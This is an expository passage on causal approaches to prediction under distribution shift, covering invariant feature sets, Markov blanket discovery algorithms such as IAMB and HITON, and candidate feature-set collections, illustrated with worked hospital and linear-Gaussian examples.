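# Predicting under distribution shift when the causal graph is uncertain

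## The prediction problem and the causal terms it needs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data on which people later use it. For example, a hospital might train a model for lung disease on its own patients, then share it with a second hospital where patients smoke less and the scanners are a different make. Accuracy usually drops when a model is moved like this. One proposal for limiting the drop, from the study of causality, is to build the model on features whose relation to the target variable, here the disease, is the same in both hospitals. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Analysts can use it to identify these features if they also know what differs between the hospitals. But they are seldom sure of the graph. Usually several graphs fit the training data about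 equally well and call for different features, and the analysts still have to deliver one predictor.

A *domain*, often called an *environment*, is a setting in which data arise, with its own joint distribution of the features X and the target variable Y. The analyst trains a predictor on data from the source domains and uses it in the target domain. In domain generalization, the analyst has no data from the target domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the analyst has features from the target domain but no values of Y. In supervised domain adaptation, the analyst has a small sample of both from the target domain.

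The *risk* of a predictor h in a domain is its expected loss there, which for squared error is E[(Y − h(X))²]. Its *excess risk* is its risk minus that of the best predictor in the class under consideration. If the best linear rule in the second hospital has risk 0.36 and the imported rule has 0.50, the excess is 0.14. *Worst-case risk* is the largest risk over a stated set of possible target domains. A rule with risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 2.9 in three possible hospitals has a worst-case risk of 2.9. A cruder rule with risk 1 in all three has a lower worst-case risk, although its risk is higher in two of the three hospitals.

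Training data alone cannot bound the risk in an arbitrary new domain, so every method needs an assumption that ties the domains together. The classical assumption is covariate shift, where the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X does not. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) weakened this to a subset of the features. An *invariant feature set* is a set of features given which Y has the same distribution in all the domains, even if the relation between Y and the other features changes. An analyst can test invariance across the source domains but must assume that it extends to the target domain, because training data cannot test this. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no nontrivial result about domain generalization is possible without an assumption of this type. Causal knowledge gives a reason to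 assume invariance for one set of features rather than another.

### Causal models and their graphs

A *structural causal model* consists of one equation for each variable,

V = f(parents of V, U),

in which U stands for influences that nobody has measured. Each equation describes a mechanism, the process that determines the value on the left from the values on the right. The observed variables on the right are the *parents*, or direct causes, of the variable on the left, and that variable is their *child*. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child yields the causal graph, which must have no loops. A two-headed arrow marks a pair of variables that share an unmeasured influence. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation and leave all the others alone. In the chain Z → X → Y with which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate the idea, fixing X at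 a constant deletes the equation for X, cuts the arrow from Z, and changes nothing in the way that Y responds to X.

A slightly longer graph can serve for the remaining terms:

tobacco price → smoking → lung disease → scan score ← scanner make

If Y is lung disease, its only parent is smoking and its only child is the scan score. The *Markov blanket* of Y consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents, so here it is smoking, scan score and scanner make. Once these three are known, the tobacco price does not help predict the disease. The scanner make belongs in the blanket even though it has no effect on the disease, because a high score is weaker evidence of disease if the scanner tends to give high scores. Unmeasured common causes can make the blanket larger.

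*D-separation* is the rule for reading such independences off a graph. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction, and a variable on the path is a collider if two of the path's arrowheads meet there. A conditioning set blocks the path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. A set that blocks every path between two variables d-separates them, which means they are independent given the set in every distribution the graph can generate. For example, conditioning on smoking blocks the path from tobacco price to disease. The path from scanner make to disease has a collider at the scan score, so the two are independent unless the analyst conditions on the score, which can make them dependent.

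Several graphs can imply the same conditional independences, and together they form a *Markov equivalence class*. Independence tests on observational data cannot tell its members apart. The class of the hospital graph has three members. All of them keep the two arrows into the scan score, because those arrows form a collider, which the tests can detect. The other two links can run price → smoking → disease, price ← smoking → disease, or price ← smoking ← disease. Smoking is the parent of the disease in the first two graphs, and the disease has no parent in the third. Common sense rules out the third graph here, but there is often no such knowledge to rely on when the variables are less familiar.

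Two kinds of partially directed graph summarize a class. A CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph) has an arrow where all members agree on the direction and a plain line where they disagree. For the hospital, the CPDAG is price — smoking — disease → score ← scanner make. A PAG (partial ancestral graph) also allows for unmeasured common causes, and it has a small circle at the end of a link wherever the members disagree about that end. In the hospital's PAG, the link between disease and score has an arrowhead at the score, because the score does not cause the disease in any member of the class, and a circle at the disease, because a hidden common cause might have produced the link. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) points out that source data determine the class under *faithfulness*, the assumption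 that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel.

### What differs between the domains

The *shift set* contains the variables whose mechanisms, meaning the equation or the distribution of its noise, differ between the source and target domains. If a second hospital calibrates its scanners differently, the shift set is {scan score}. If the hospital is in a country where tobacco is more expensive, the shift set is {tobacco price}. Fewer of its patients smoke and fewer are ill, but smoking and disease are not in the shift set because people respond to prices, and lungs respond to smoke, in the same way as in the source domain.

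A *selection diagram* is a causal graph with an extra node S that has an arrow to every variable in the shift set. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), for instance, uses one such diagram for two populations with different age distributions, and another for two populations with the same age distribution but in which a variable Z depends on age in different ways. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) defines an arrow from S to mean only that the variable's mechanism might differ between the domains. Each missing arrow is an assumption that the mechanism is the same in both.

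A feature set that d-separates Y from S is invariant. If S points to the scan score, smoking alone is an invariant set, because the score is a collider that blocks the path S → score ← disease. Adding the score to the set opens the path and in general destroys the invariance. If the second hospital instead differs only in its mix of scanner makes, S points to scanner make. The whole Markov blanket is then invariant, because conditioning on the make blocks the path S → make → score ← disease. If nobody recorded the make, smoking and score together are again not invariant in general.

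### Why the parents give a stable predictor

Let Y = f(parents of Y, ε), where the noise ε is independent of the parents, and let f and the distribution of ε be the same in every domain. Everything else may change, including the distribution of the parents and all the effects of Y. The distribution of Y given its parents is then the same in every domain, because it depends only on f and the distribution of ε. Bühlmann (2018) proves this in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

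The argument holds only if Y's own mechanism doesn't change. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) covers the limiting case where shifts in both the features and Y can be arbitrarily strong. Every linear predictor, including the causal one, then has infinite worst-case risk. If the shifts in Y are bounded, the causal coefficients still protect against arbitrary shifts in the features.

The data must also contain all the parents. Suppose workplace dust also damages the lungs, nobody has recorded it, and smokers hold dusty jobs more often in one region than in another. The dust is then part of ε, so ε is no longer independent of smoking, and the relation of disease to smoking alone differs between the regions. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) works through a linear case in which a hidden variable affects both a feature and Y. The true causal coefficient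 predicted worse than ordinary least squares at every size of shift in the hidden variable.

### Best in the worst case, often worse in a mild one

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved that the conditional mean of Y given an invariant feature set has the smallest worst-case risk over all target domains in which Y has the same distribution given that set as it had in training. For each of these domains, there is a second in which Y and the invariant features have the same joint distribution but all remaining features are pure noise. The conditional mean has the same risk in both domains, and no predictor has lower risk in the second. Any other predictor therefore has at least as much risk in the second domain as the conditional mean has in the first. Because this holds for every domain we could start from, no other predictor can have a smaller worst-case risk.

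When the invariant set is the parents, this result applies to arbitrary interventions on the features. In a linear model, the coefficients that minimize the worst-case risk over all such interventions are the causal ones. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to nonlinear models with hidden confounders, which are unmeasured causes of both the features and Y. In these models, the causal function minimizes the worst-case risk if the possible interventions include one that makes the features independent of the confounders.

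The guarantee concerns the largest risk over a very large set of domains and promises nothing about the risk in any particular one. An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues makes the price easy to calculate. A hidden variable H affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise,

where A is +1 or −1 with equal probability and H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, and least squares on the training data gives 5/3. Replace A by a fixed shift t. The causal predictor then has risk 5 whatever t is, and the least-squares predictor has risk (29 + 4t²)/9. Least squares stays ahead until the shift reaches 2, twice the size of the variation that A produced in training. If real shifts are often this mild, that would fit the finding of Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, that models with all available features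 beat causal ones in each of 16 prediction tasks.

The parents can also lose under a large shift, when some effect of Y happens to be reliable. In a classification example by Jalaldoust and colleagues, Y is the parity of ten binary causes, except that a hidden factor flips it in 20% of cases. A feature W records the hidden factor almost without error in two source domains and at random in the target domain. Another feature, Z, copies Y nine times out of ten and W otherwise, through a mechanism that does not shift. The error rates are:

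| Features in the predictor | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The direct causes are perfectly stable, at five times the target error of a feature that lies downstream of Y.

### Two graphs that training data cannot separate

So far the graph has been known, but in the following example, which later sections also use, it is unknown. Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r = 0.8. Z causes Y in graph A, and Y causes Z in graph B.

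- Graph A: Y = rZ + e, where e has variance 1 − r² and is independent of Z.
- Graph B: Z = rY + u, where u has variance 1 − r² and is independent of Y.

If all the variables are Gaussian, the two models produce the same joint distribution, because means, variances and the correlation determine a Gaussian distribution completely. No amount of training data can then distinguish the two graphs. Christiansen and colleagues also give the linear Gaussian setting with a single feature as an example where the data do not identify the causal function. According to Bühlmann, specific assumptions about nonlinearity, non-Gaussian distributions or the error variances can make such graphs distinguishable.

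At deployment, Z's equation gains a term s that is independent of everything else and equals +t or −t, each with probability one half. The predictor is cZ for some number c.

Under graph A, Y responds to Z as it did before, so the error is Y − cZ = (r − c)Z + e. The mean square of Z has grown to 1 + t², and e is unaffected. Hence

risk under A = (r − c)²(1 + t²) + 1 − r².

Under graph B the shift enters Z without touching Y. Write Z = Z₀ + s, where Z₀ = rY + u is the value that Z would have had without the shift. The error is (Y − cZ₀) − cs. The mean square of its first part is the training risk, 1 − 2cr + c², which equals (r − c)² + 1 − r². The second part adds c²t². Hence

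risk under B = (r − c)² + c²t² + 1 − r².

With t = 0 the two formulas coincide, and c = r minimizes the risk, at 0.36. At t = 2 this training-optimal predictor still has risk 0.36 under A, but its risk under B is 0.36 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.92. Ignoring Z (c = 0) is the causal choice under B, where Y has no parents. It has risk 1 under B but 3.56 under A. Averaging the two values of c with equal weight gives a higher risk under each graph than that graph's causal choice. Features from the target domain can't show which graph is right without values of Y, because Z is a standard Gaussian variable plus s under both graphs and so has the same new distribution.

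### Which graph, which mechanisms, how far

The example treats the graph as uncertain but assumes that the shift acts on Z and has size 2. In practice, the target and size of a shift are just as uncertain as the graph.

Kostin and colleagues use a skin cancer example to separate uncertainty about the shift set from uncertainty about the graph. The graph is known and has two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. Two patient populations differ in skin tone, which shifts one group of symptoms, but nobody knows whether the other group shifts too. If it does, only the causes form a safe set. If it does not, the causes and that group together are also invariant and could well predict better.

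In the two-variable example the location of the shift matters as much as the direction of the arrow. Let s enter the equation for Y instead of the one for Z. Under graph A the risk of cZ is then (r − c)² + 1 − r² + t², and no choice of c removes the last term. Under graph B, Y varies more widely and Z follows it, which gives a risk of (1 − cr)²(1 + t²) + c²(1 − r²). At t = 2 the four cases are:

| Graph and shifted variable | Risk of c = 0.8 | Risk of c = 0 |
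|---|---|---|
| A (Z causes Y), Z shifts | 0.36 | 3.56 |
| B (Y causes Z), Z shifts | 2.92 | 1.00 |
| A (Z causes Y), Y shifts | 4.36 | 5.00 |
| B (Y causes Z), Y shifts | 0.88 | 5.00 |

Knowing for certain that Y causes Z is not enough to decide whether to use Z to predict Y. Dropping Z is right if Z's mechanism changes, but it is a serious mistake if Y's mechanism changes instead.

The size of the shift can reverse the choice again. Under graph B with a shift in Z, the predictor with c = 0.8 has risk 0.36 + 0.64t², which is below the causal predictor's risk of 1 whenever t is less than 1. Christiansen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for interventions on the features. A predictor that is optimal for a stated set of shifts has a worst-case risk no higher than that of the causal function if the real shifts belong to the set. If they fall outside it, the causal function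 can be better.

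## Finding the target's parents and Markov blanket from data

An analyst who wants to predict a single variable can leave most of the causal graph unknown. If all the features are known, the distribution of the target Y is

P(Y | all features) ∝ P(Y | parents of Y) × ∏ P(C | parents of C),

where the product runs over the children C of Y. The other factors of the joint distribution do not contain Y, so they cancel. What remains involves only the Markov blanket of Y, which in the hospital graph is smoking, scan score and scanner make. Variables outside the blanket can become useful again only if the analyst drops one of its members.

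Local causal discovery searches only for this region, which can take much less computation than recovering the whole graph. In *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects*, Gupta, Childers and Lipton (2023) ran the PC algorithm, a standard method that recovers a whole Markov equivalence class from independence tests, on a network of 44 variables. It needed about 1.47 million tests, even though every test gave the right answer. A local search can stop once it has determined the edges at the target. Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov (2003) reported that algorithms for whole networks did not scale beyond a few hundred variables at the time, while their own local algorithms ran on thousands.

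### Growing and shrinking a blanket

Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov proposed IAMB (incremental association Markov blanket) in *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery*. Its forward phase starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature most strongly associated with the target given the features already in the set. It stops when no remaining feature depends on the target given the set. The backward phase then removes each feature that is independent of the target given the rest of the set.

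For an example with five variables, take the hospital graph without the tobacco price and add a referral priority, which the clinic calculates from a patient's smoking and scan score:

- disease = 0.6 × smoking + noise
- score = 0.7 × disease + 0.5 × make + noise
- priority = smoking + score + noise

Smoking and make are independent with variance 1, where "make" is a number for how high a scanner's scores tend to run. The noise terms have variances 0.64, 0.26 and 0.16, which gives disease and score variance 1 as well. The blanket of the disease is smoking, score and make. A natural measure of association here is the partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two variables after regressing both on the conditioning set. With unlimited data, the forward phase would find these partial correlations with the disease:

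| Already admitted | Priority | Score | Smoking | Make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Priority | – | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.34 |
| Priority, make | – | 0.47 | −0.22 | – |
| Priority, make, score | – | – | 0.18 | – |

IAMB adds the priority first, although it is not in the blanket, because it combines information from smoking and the score. It adds make second. Make is uncorrelated with the disease on its own, but both affect the score, and the priority is downstream of the score, so the two become dependent after conditioning on the priority. IAMB then adds the score and smoking. In the backward phase, the priority's partial correlation with the disease is exactly zero given the other three variables, so IAMB removes it and returns the correct blanket.

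The older Grow-Shrink algorithm has the same two phases but goes through the features in a fixed order and admits each one that shows dependence. *FEPI-MB*, a paper on genetic markers of disease, notes that IAMB may admit fewer false members in the first phase. Both algorithms are correct if the tests are reliable and the distribution is faithful to the graph, but both need very large samples, partly because they condition on the entire current set. With ten binary features in the set, a test splits the data across 1,024 combinations of values.

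### Finding the neighbours first

HITON (Aliferis, Tsamardinos and Statnikov, 2003) avoids some of these large conditioning sets by first looking for the features that share an edge with the target. A common version considers features in order of their correlation with the target and discards a feature if it is independent of the target given some (possibly empty) subset of the features kept so far. A final pass applies the same test to the features that remain.

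In the example, HITON adds the priority first and then the score. It also adds smoking, because smoking's partial correlation with the disease is nonzero given any subset of those two. The make is independent of the disease without conditioning on anything, so HITON discards it. The final pass removes the priority, which is independent of the disease given smoking and the score. The two remaining variables, smoking and the score, are the disease's true neighbours.

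To find the children's other parents, the algorithm runs the same search around each neighbour. The score's neighbours are disease, make and priority. Make and disease are independent when nothing is conditioned on, but their partial correlation given the score is −0.57. Only conditioning on a collider can create this dependence, so make belongs in the blanket. Priority fails the same check.

HITON runs more independence tests than IAMB but conditions on fewer variables in each. Its weakness is that a single mistaken finding of independence is enough to eliminate a true neighbour.

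### Directing the edges at the target

The search has also directed the edge from disease to score, because disease and make meet at the score. The score is therefore a child of the disease. The edge between smoking and disease remains undirected because it can point either way within the equivalence class. A local algorithm therefore returns three groups of neighbours: parents, children and features whose edge to the target is undirected.

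Another cause of the disease would settle whether smoking is a parent. Suppose the data include workplace dust, and dust and smoking are independent until the analyst conditions on the disease. The disease is then a collider and both are its parents. Variables further from the disease can also help. Most local algorithms explore the target's neighbours, then their neighbours, and use any colliders they find to orient edges back towards the target. Gupta and colleagues proposed a more direct check. Suppose tobacco price and parental smoking both affect smoking and are independent of each other, but become dependent given the disease. The disease must then lie downstream of a collider between them. The smallest set of the disease's neighbours that separates it from price and parental smoking is {smoking}, so smoking is a parent.

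Which strategy needs fewer tests depends on the graph. If a dense part of the graph lies between the target and the collider, exploring outward can take exponentially more tests than the direct check, and for other graphs the reverse is true. Running both in parallel and stopping when either finishes takes at most twice as many tests as the one that needs fewer. Neither strategy can orient an edge whose direction differs between graphs in the equivalence class. Gupta and colleagues simulated 250 random graphs, and in about 77% of them every edge at the chosen node could be oriented. In the rest, at least one neighbour could not be identified as a parent or a child, even with perfect tests.

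Even without the missing direction, we can tell whether some features are downstream of the target. *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference* (2025) uses two tests that need only the target's known parents and undirected neighbours. A feature is definitely not downstream if it is independent of the target given the known parents. It is definitely downstream if it depends on the target given both the known parents and the undirected neighbours. In the example, the disease has no known parents and one undirected neighbour, smoking. Make is independent of the disease, so it is not downstream. Score and priority both depend on the disease given smoking, so both are downstream.

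Running an ordinary algorithm on only the neighbourhood can produce false edges, because the variables that would separate two features may lie outside it. *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery* (2025) characterizes these edges for PC. In *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed which findings remain reliable. Whether a feature shares an edge with the target can always be determined from the blanket alone, but colliders that don't involve the target can be false, and some that do can be missing. Their algorithm keeps only the reliable findings from each region and moves on to the next until no further region could change an edge at the target.

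Stronger assumptions can replace the missing evidence. *Structural restrictions in local causal discovery* (Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin, 2023) restricts the form of the target's mechanism and assumes almost nothing about the other variables. Under some of these restrictions, observational data from one domain are enough to identify the target's parents. The result then depends on a functional form that the analyst has to justify.

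### What the blanket adds and what it risks

The formula at the start of this section contains the target's mechanism and the mechanism of every child. A predictor built on the blanket uses all of them and is optimal in the training domain. If a child's mechanism changes, the distribution of Y given the blanket generally changes too. A predictor built on the parents uses only the target's mechanism.

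In the example, the best predictor from smoking alone has risk 0.64, and the best predictor from the blanket has risk 0.29. Now suppose the second hospital calibrates its scanners so that every score is higher by t. The blanket predictor multiplies the score by about 0.78, so its risk becomes

0.29 + 0.61t².

The parent predictor still has risk 0.64. The blanket predictor's risk reaches that level when t is about 0.76, roughly three quarters of the score's standard deviation in training, and rises to 2.73 at t = 2. But if the hospitals differ only in their mix of scanner makes, the blanket is invariant and its predictor keeps its risk of 0.29. Using the parents alone would then more than double the risk.

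The literature does not always distinguish the target's parents from its Markov blanket. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) calls the whole blanket the "causal features" and discusses them as a route to domain generalization. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) lists Markov blanket selection among the methods for clinical models that have to work in new populations. Within one population, features outside the blanket are redundant and can be left out. Using the blanket in another population also requires assuming that the children's mechanisms stay the same.

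### Does knowing the blanket improve prediction?

Even without a shift, using only the blanket may not improve predictions, because the full set of features contains the same information. With unlimited data, a model could learn to ignore the redundant columns. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) studied limited data using 3,450 regression tasks generated from random causal graphs with 40 to 1,000 features. Each task had 1,000 samples, and the mechanisms came from six families, both linear and nonlinear. (A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket with no redundant members, which is how this text uses "blanket".)

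They then trained six types of model on all the features and again on the true blanket, which they knew from the simulation. The median reduction in root-mean-square error was:

| Model | Reduction from using the true blanket |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Neural network (MLP) | 24% |
| TabICL | 18% |
| TabPFN | 12% |
| XGBoost | 4% |
| Lasso | 2% |

TabICL and TabPFN are neural networks pretrained on synthetic tables, and they predict on a new table without further fitting. XGBoost, which builds decision trees, and the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, already select features, so they have less to gain. The gain was small below 200 features and grew as tables became wider and more redundant.

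When ordinary least squares is fitted to n samples of p Gaussian features that include the whole blanket, estimating the coefficients adds exactly σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected risk, where σ² is the noise variance. With n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, using a blanket of 20 features adds about 0.02, while using a full set of 400 adds about 0.67.

The gain mostly disappeared when Wan and colleagues had to estimate the blanket. They tried GES, which searches over whole graphs for the best score, along with Grow-Shrink and HITON. GES finished 9.4% of its tasks at 80 features and none at 100. The two local methods reached only 200. The table gives their precision (the share of selected features that belong to the blanket), their recall (the share of the blanket that they found) and how often the selected features beat the full set:

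| Method and number of features | Precision | Recall | Wins, ridge | Wins, TabPFN | Wins, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow-Shrink, 40 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 48.6% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Grow-Shrink, 100 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| Grow-Shrink, 200 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 98.9% | 37.4% | 77.9% |
| HITON, 40 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 10.5% | 5.0% | 25.3% |
| HITON, 100 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
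| HITON, 200 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 58.0% | 1.1% | 55.8% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that estimated blankets rarely beat the full feature set. This is fair for TabPFN but too strong for ridge regression at 200 features, where the Grow-Shrink blanket beat the full set almost every time. Grow-Shrink had its lowest precision and highest recall in that setting.

That pattern fits their explanation. Measures of exact recovery count a missed member and an extra one as equal mistakes, but the two errors affect prediction differently. An extra feature adds some estimation variance, which shrinks as the sample grows, while a missing member removes information that more data cannot restore, unless other features carry it. When Wan and colleagues altered the true blanket by hand, omitting a feature hurt performance more than adding one for every model. For TabPFN, they estimate that a selection needs a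 recall above roughly 0.8 to beat the full set. Exact recovery is therefore the wrong objective for prediction, and many larger sets that contain the blanket also do better than all the features. They suggest training the feature selection and the predictor together and penalizing missed members more heavily.

The study does not test distribution shift. Wan and colleagues assume that the same graph governs training and test data and that no mechanism changes between them. Their advice to include a feature when in doubt could be harmful if a child's mechanism changes. In the hospital example with t = 2, even the exact blanket has more than four times the risk of the parent alone.

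### Weak dependence, near-cancellation and hidden causes

The algorithms are most likely to miss smoking, the only parent in the example. IAMB tests it last, when its partial correlation is 0.18. The usual test (Fisher's z) multiplies a slightly transformed partial correlation by √(n − k − 3), where k is the size of the conditioning set, and dependence is inferred at the 5% level if the absolute value of the result is above 1.96. With 100 patients the expected value is 1.77, so more often than not IAMB would stop without adding smoking and then keep the priority as a substitute. It would return priority, score and make, which predict well in training but include no parent of the disease.

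The −0.04 in the second row of the earlier table is a bigger problem for HITON. Smoking affects the disease, but given the priority the two are almost uncorrelated because two contributions nearly cancel, which is a near-violation of faithfulness. With 1,000 patients, the expected test statistic is only about 1.3 in absolute value, so HITON would discard smoking in about three samples out of four. IAMB would nearly always keep smoking because it never relies on that test to admit it.

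Gupta and colleagues describe similar cases for directing edges. In one graph, a cancellation makes the outward search delete an edge and miss a parent that their direct check still finds. Other cancellations in the same graph cause errors in the direct check but not in the outward search. Gupta and colleagues also give tests that detect some, but not all, violations.

Hidden common causes change the Markov blanket. *A greedy feature selection algorithm for Big Data of high dimensionality* states that the blanket then contains every variable that shares an edge with the target, and every variable connected to the target by a path whose intermediate variables are all colliders. For example, suppose an unrecorded gene affects both lung disease and coughing, and pollen also causes coughing. Coughing is a collider on the path disease ↔ coughing ← pollen, so pollen is in the disease's blanket,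 although it neither causes the disease nor results from it.

Selection bias adds further edges. In an example from Li and colleagues, cells with high expression of two genes survive better in culture, so the genes are associated among the surviving cells even though neither affects the other. A hospital that scans only the patients it has referred might have the same problem. In graphs that allow for hidden causes, an arrow into the target can represent an indirect effect, and a hidden common cause may also act on the same two variables. The features that look like parents may then not give a stable predictor, as happened with the unrecorded workplace dust.

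### Reporting several sets instead of one

A single run hides how close these decisions were. The simplest remedy is to repeat the search at several significance levels. In the hospital example, if priority, make and score enter first as before, the approximate probability that IAMB admits smoking is:

| Significance level | 100 patients | 400 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 99% |
| 5% | 43% | 95% |
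| 1% | 21% | 85% |

Analysts often choose a strict significance level to avoid false discoveries, but in a small sample this makes them much more likely to miss a parent. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010) examined the role of such parameters and added versions of their local algorithms that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false members among the selected features. This limits superfluous features but not missed ones.

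In practice, an analyst does not know the true partial correlations, so they have to estimate such frequencies by resampling. Each bootstrap round draws patients with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, then repeats the entire search and records the result. The analyst runs perhaps 500 rounds. Repeated patients can make independent variables look dependent, so a useful check is to draw half of the patients without replacement instead.

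Counting whole sets is better than counting single features, because single-feature frequencies don't show which features appear together. Suppose smoking appears in 45% of the runs and the priority in 55%. If the two never appear together, the data support two rival sets, each with one of them. If they often appear together, many runs must contain neither. Results from different algorithms belong in the same list, since different violations of faithfulness mislead them. Gupta and colleagues do this for causal effects by taking the union of the answers from their two searches. The union contains all the correct values if the assumptions of at least one search hold.

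Resampling cannot measure uncertainty about an edge's direction within an equivalence class. Every run may leave the edge between smoking and disease undirected, and that 100% frequency means only that the data cannot determine the direction. The analyst has to allow for both directions in the rest of the analysis.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabCausal*, pretrained a neural network for causal discovery on many different simulated causal systems. Given a new table, the network returns a probability for an arrow in each direction between every pair of variables, in one pass and without searching. Likely arrows into the target suggest its parents, and likely arrows out of it suggest its children. On simulated observational data with 5 to 20 variables, the network's average F1 score for arrows (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.81, the highest of the methods compared. It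 also scored highest on 13 real observational datasets with known graphs, but its F1 score there was only 0.32. With experimental data, its scores were higher, at 0.95 on simulated data and 0.42 on the seven real datasets that included such data.

When observational data fit both directions of an arrow equally well, the network's output can favor one only because of the systems its developers chose to simulate. The developers do not claim that its probabilities are calibrated, and they do not address hidden common causes or strong selection, so arrows with probability 0.9 may not be right nine times out of ten in a hospital's data.

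## Turning an uncertain graph into a list of candidate feature sets

An analyst who has searched for the target variable's neighbours often ends up with several plausible graphs and several guesses about the shift set, meaning what will differ in the target domain. Each pairing of a graph with a shift set determines which features to use. The analyst can list the feature sets from all the pairings, which form the *candidate collection*. They can then train a predictor on each set and choose between the predictors later, instead of committing to one pairing at the start.

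### Building the collection

For a given graph and shift set, Kostin and colleagues find the feature sets that d-separate the target Y from the shift node S, then keep only those not contained in a larger separating set. With enough data, an invariant set predicts at least as well as any invariant subset of it, so the smaller sets are unnecessary.

If there are no hidden common causes, the only remaining set contains all features except the shifted children of Y and everything downstream of those children. For example, if the second hospital calibrates its scanners differently, the set excludes the scan score and keeps tobacco price, smoking and scanner make. Kostin and colleagues call this set the *stable blanket*. The term comes from *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019), which proves that, under mild conditions, some feature set generalizes across environments with the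 lowest possible squared error. It also splits the Markov blanket into a stable and a non-stable part. In the hospital example, the stable part is smoking, and the non-stable part is the scan score and the scanner make, which is informative only together with the score.

When several graphs or shift sets are plausible, the collection includes every feature set produced by any pairing of a graph with a shift set. In the earlier two-variable example with a shift in Z, graph A (Z causes Y) gives the set {Z} and graph B (Y causes Z) gives the empty set. The collection contains both, and their predictors are c = 0.8 and c = 0, respectively, in the earlier tables. If the true graph and the true shift set are among those considered, at least one set in the collection predicts in the target domain as well as any invariant feature set. All of this assumes that Y's own mechanism does not change.

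A variable that is a parent of Y in every plausible graph belongs to every set in the collection, even if the analyst knows nothing about the shift set. Adding a parent to a separating set never breaks the separation. Conditioning on a parent can open a path from S only if the path has a collider at the parent or upstream of it. But then a path from S into that collider, down to the parent and into Y was open before the analyst added the parent, so the set did not separate Y from S.

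### A four-feature example

Kostin and colleagues use an example with two causes and two effects of Y:

- X1 = U1 and X2 = U2
- Y = X1 + X2 + U
- X3 = Y + U3 and X4 = Y + U4

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target domain, the equations for X1, X2 and X3 each gain a constant t, while the equation for X4 stays the same.

Once X1 and X2 are known, only U is left to predict. The difference X4 − X1 − X2 equals U + U4, which is a noisy reading of U, and the best estimate of U from it is half its value. X3 gives another reading of the same quality in the source domain, and the best estimate from both is a third of their sum. Substituting the target equations into the resulting predictors gives:

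| Features | Predictor trained on the source | Error in the target domain | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | X1 + X2 | U | 1 |
| X1, X2, X4 | (X1 + X2 + X4)/2 | (U − U4)/2 | 1/2 |
| All four | (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4)/3 | (U − U3 − U4 − t)/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The shifts in X1 and X2 do not harm the three predictors because each includes both variables. Including only some of Y's parents would not be enough. A predictor that uses X1 alone has target risk 2 + t², even though X1 causes Y.

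If the analyst knows the graph and the shift set, the collection has one member, {X1, X2, X4}. Now suppose it is unclear whether X4 shifts too. The possible shift sets are {X1, X2, X3} and {X1, X2, X3, X4}, and the collection becomes

{X1, X2, X4} and {X1, X2}.

The smaller set, {X1, X2}, stays on the list because the larger set, {X1, X2, X4}, may not be invariant. If X4 also shifts by t, the predictor from the larger set has risk 1/2 + t²/4, while the predictor from the parents, X1 and X2, still has risk 1. An analyst who knows nothing about the shift set has to add {X1, X2, X3} and the full set, which makes four candidates out of 16 possible feature sets, all containing X1 and X2.

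Features from the target domain can sometimes settle such a question without any values of Y. If X4's mechanism is the same in both domains, the distribution of X4 given X1 and X2 is also the same. If X4 has shifted, its mean is higher by t at the same values of X1 and X2. Comparing the two domains would show which is true and reduce the collection to one set.

### How long the list can get

Each child of Y that might have shifted can double the number of candidates. Ten such children, none of them downstream of another, give 1,024 sets. Hidden common causes can produce several candidates even if the analyst knows both the graph and the shift set. In the earlier example of the gene and the pollen that both cause coughing, suppose that the pollen is unrecorded too and also irritates the eyes, and that the second hospital records eye irritation differently. The path from S to the disease is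 then

S → eye irritation ← pollen → coughing ← gene → disease.

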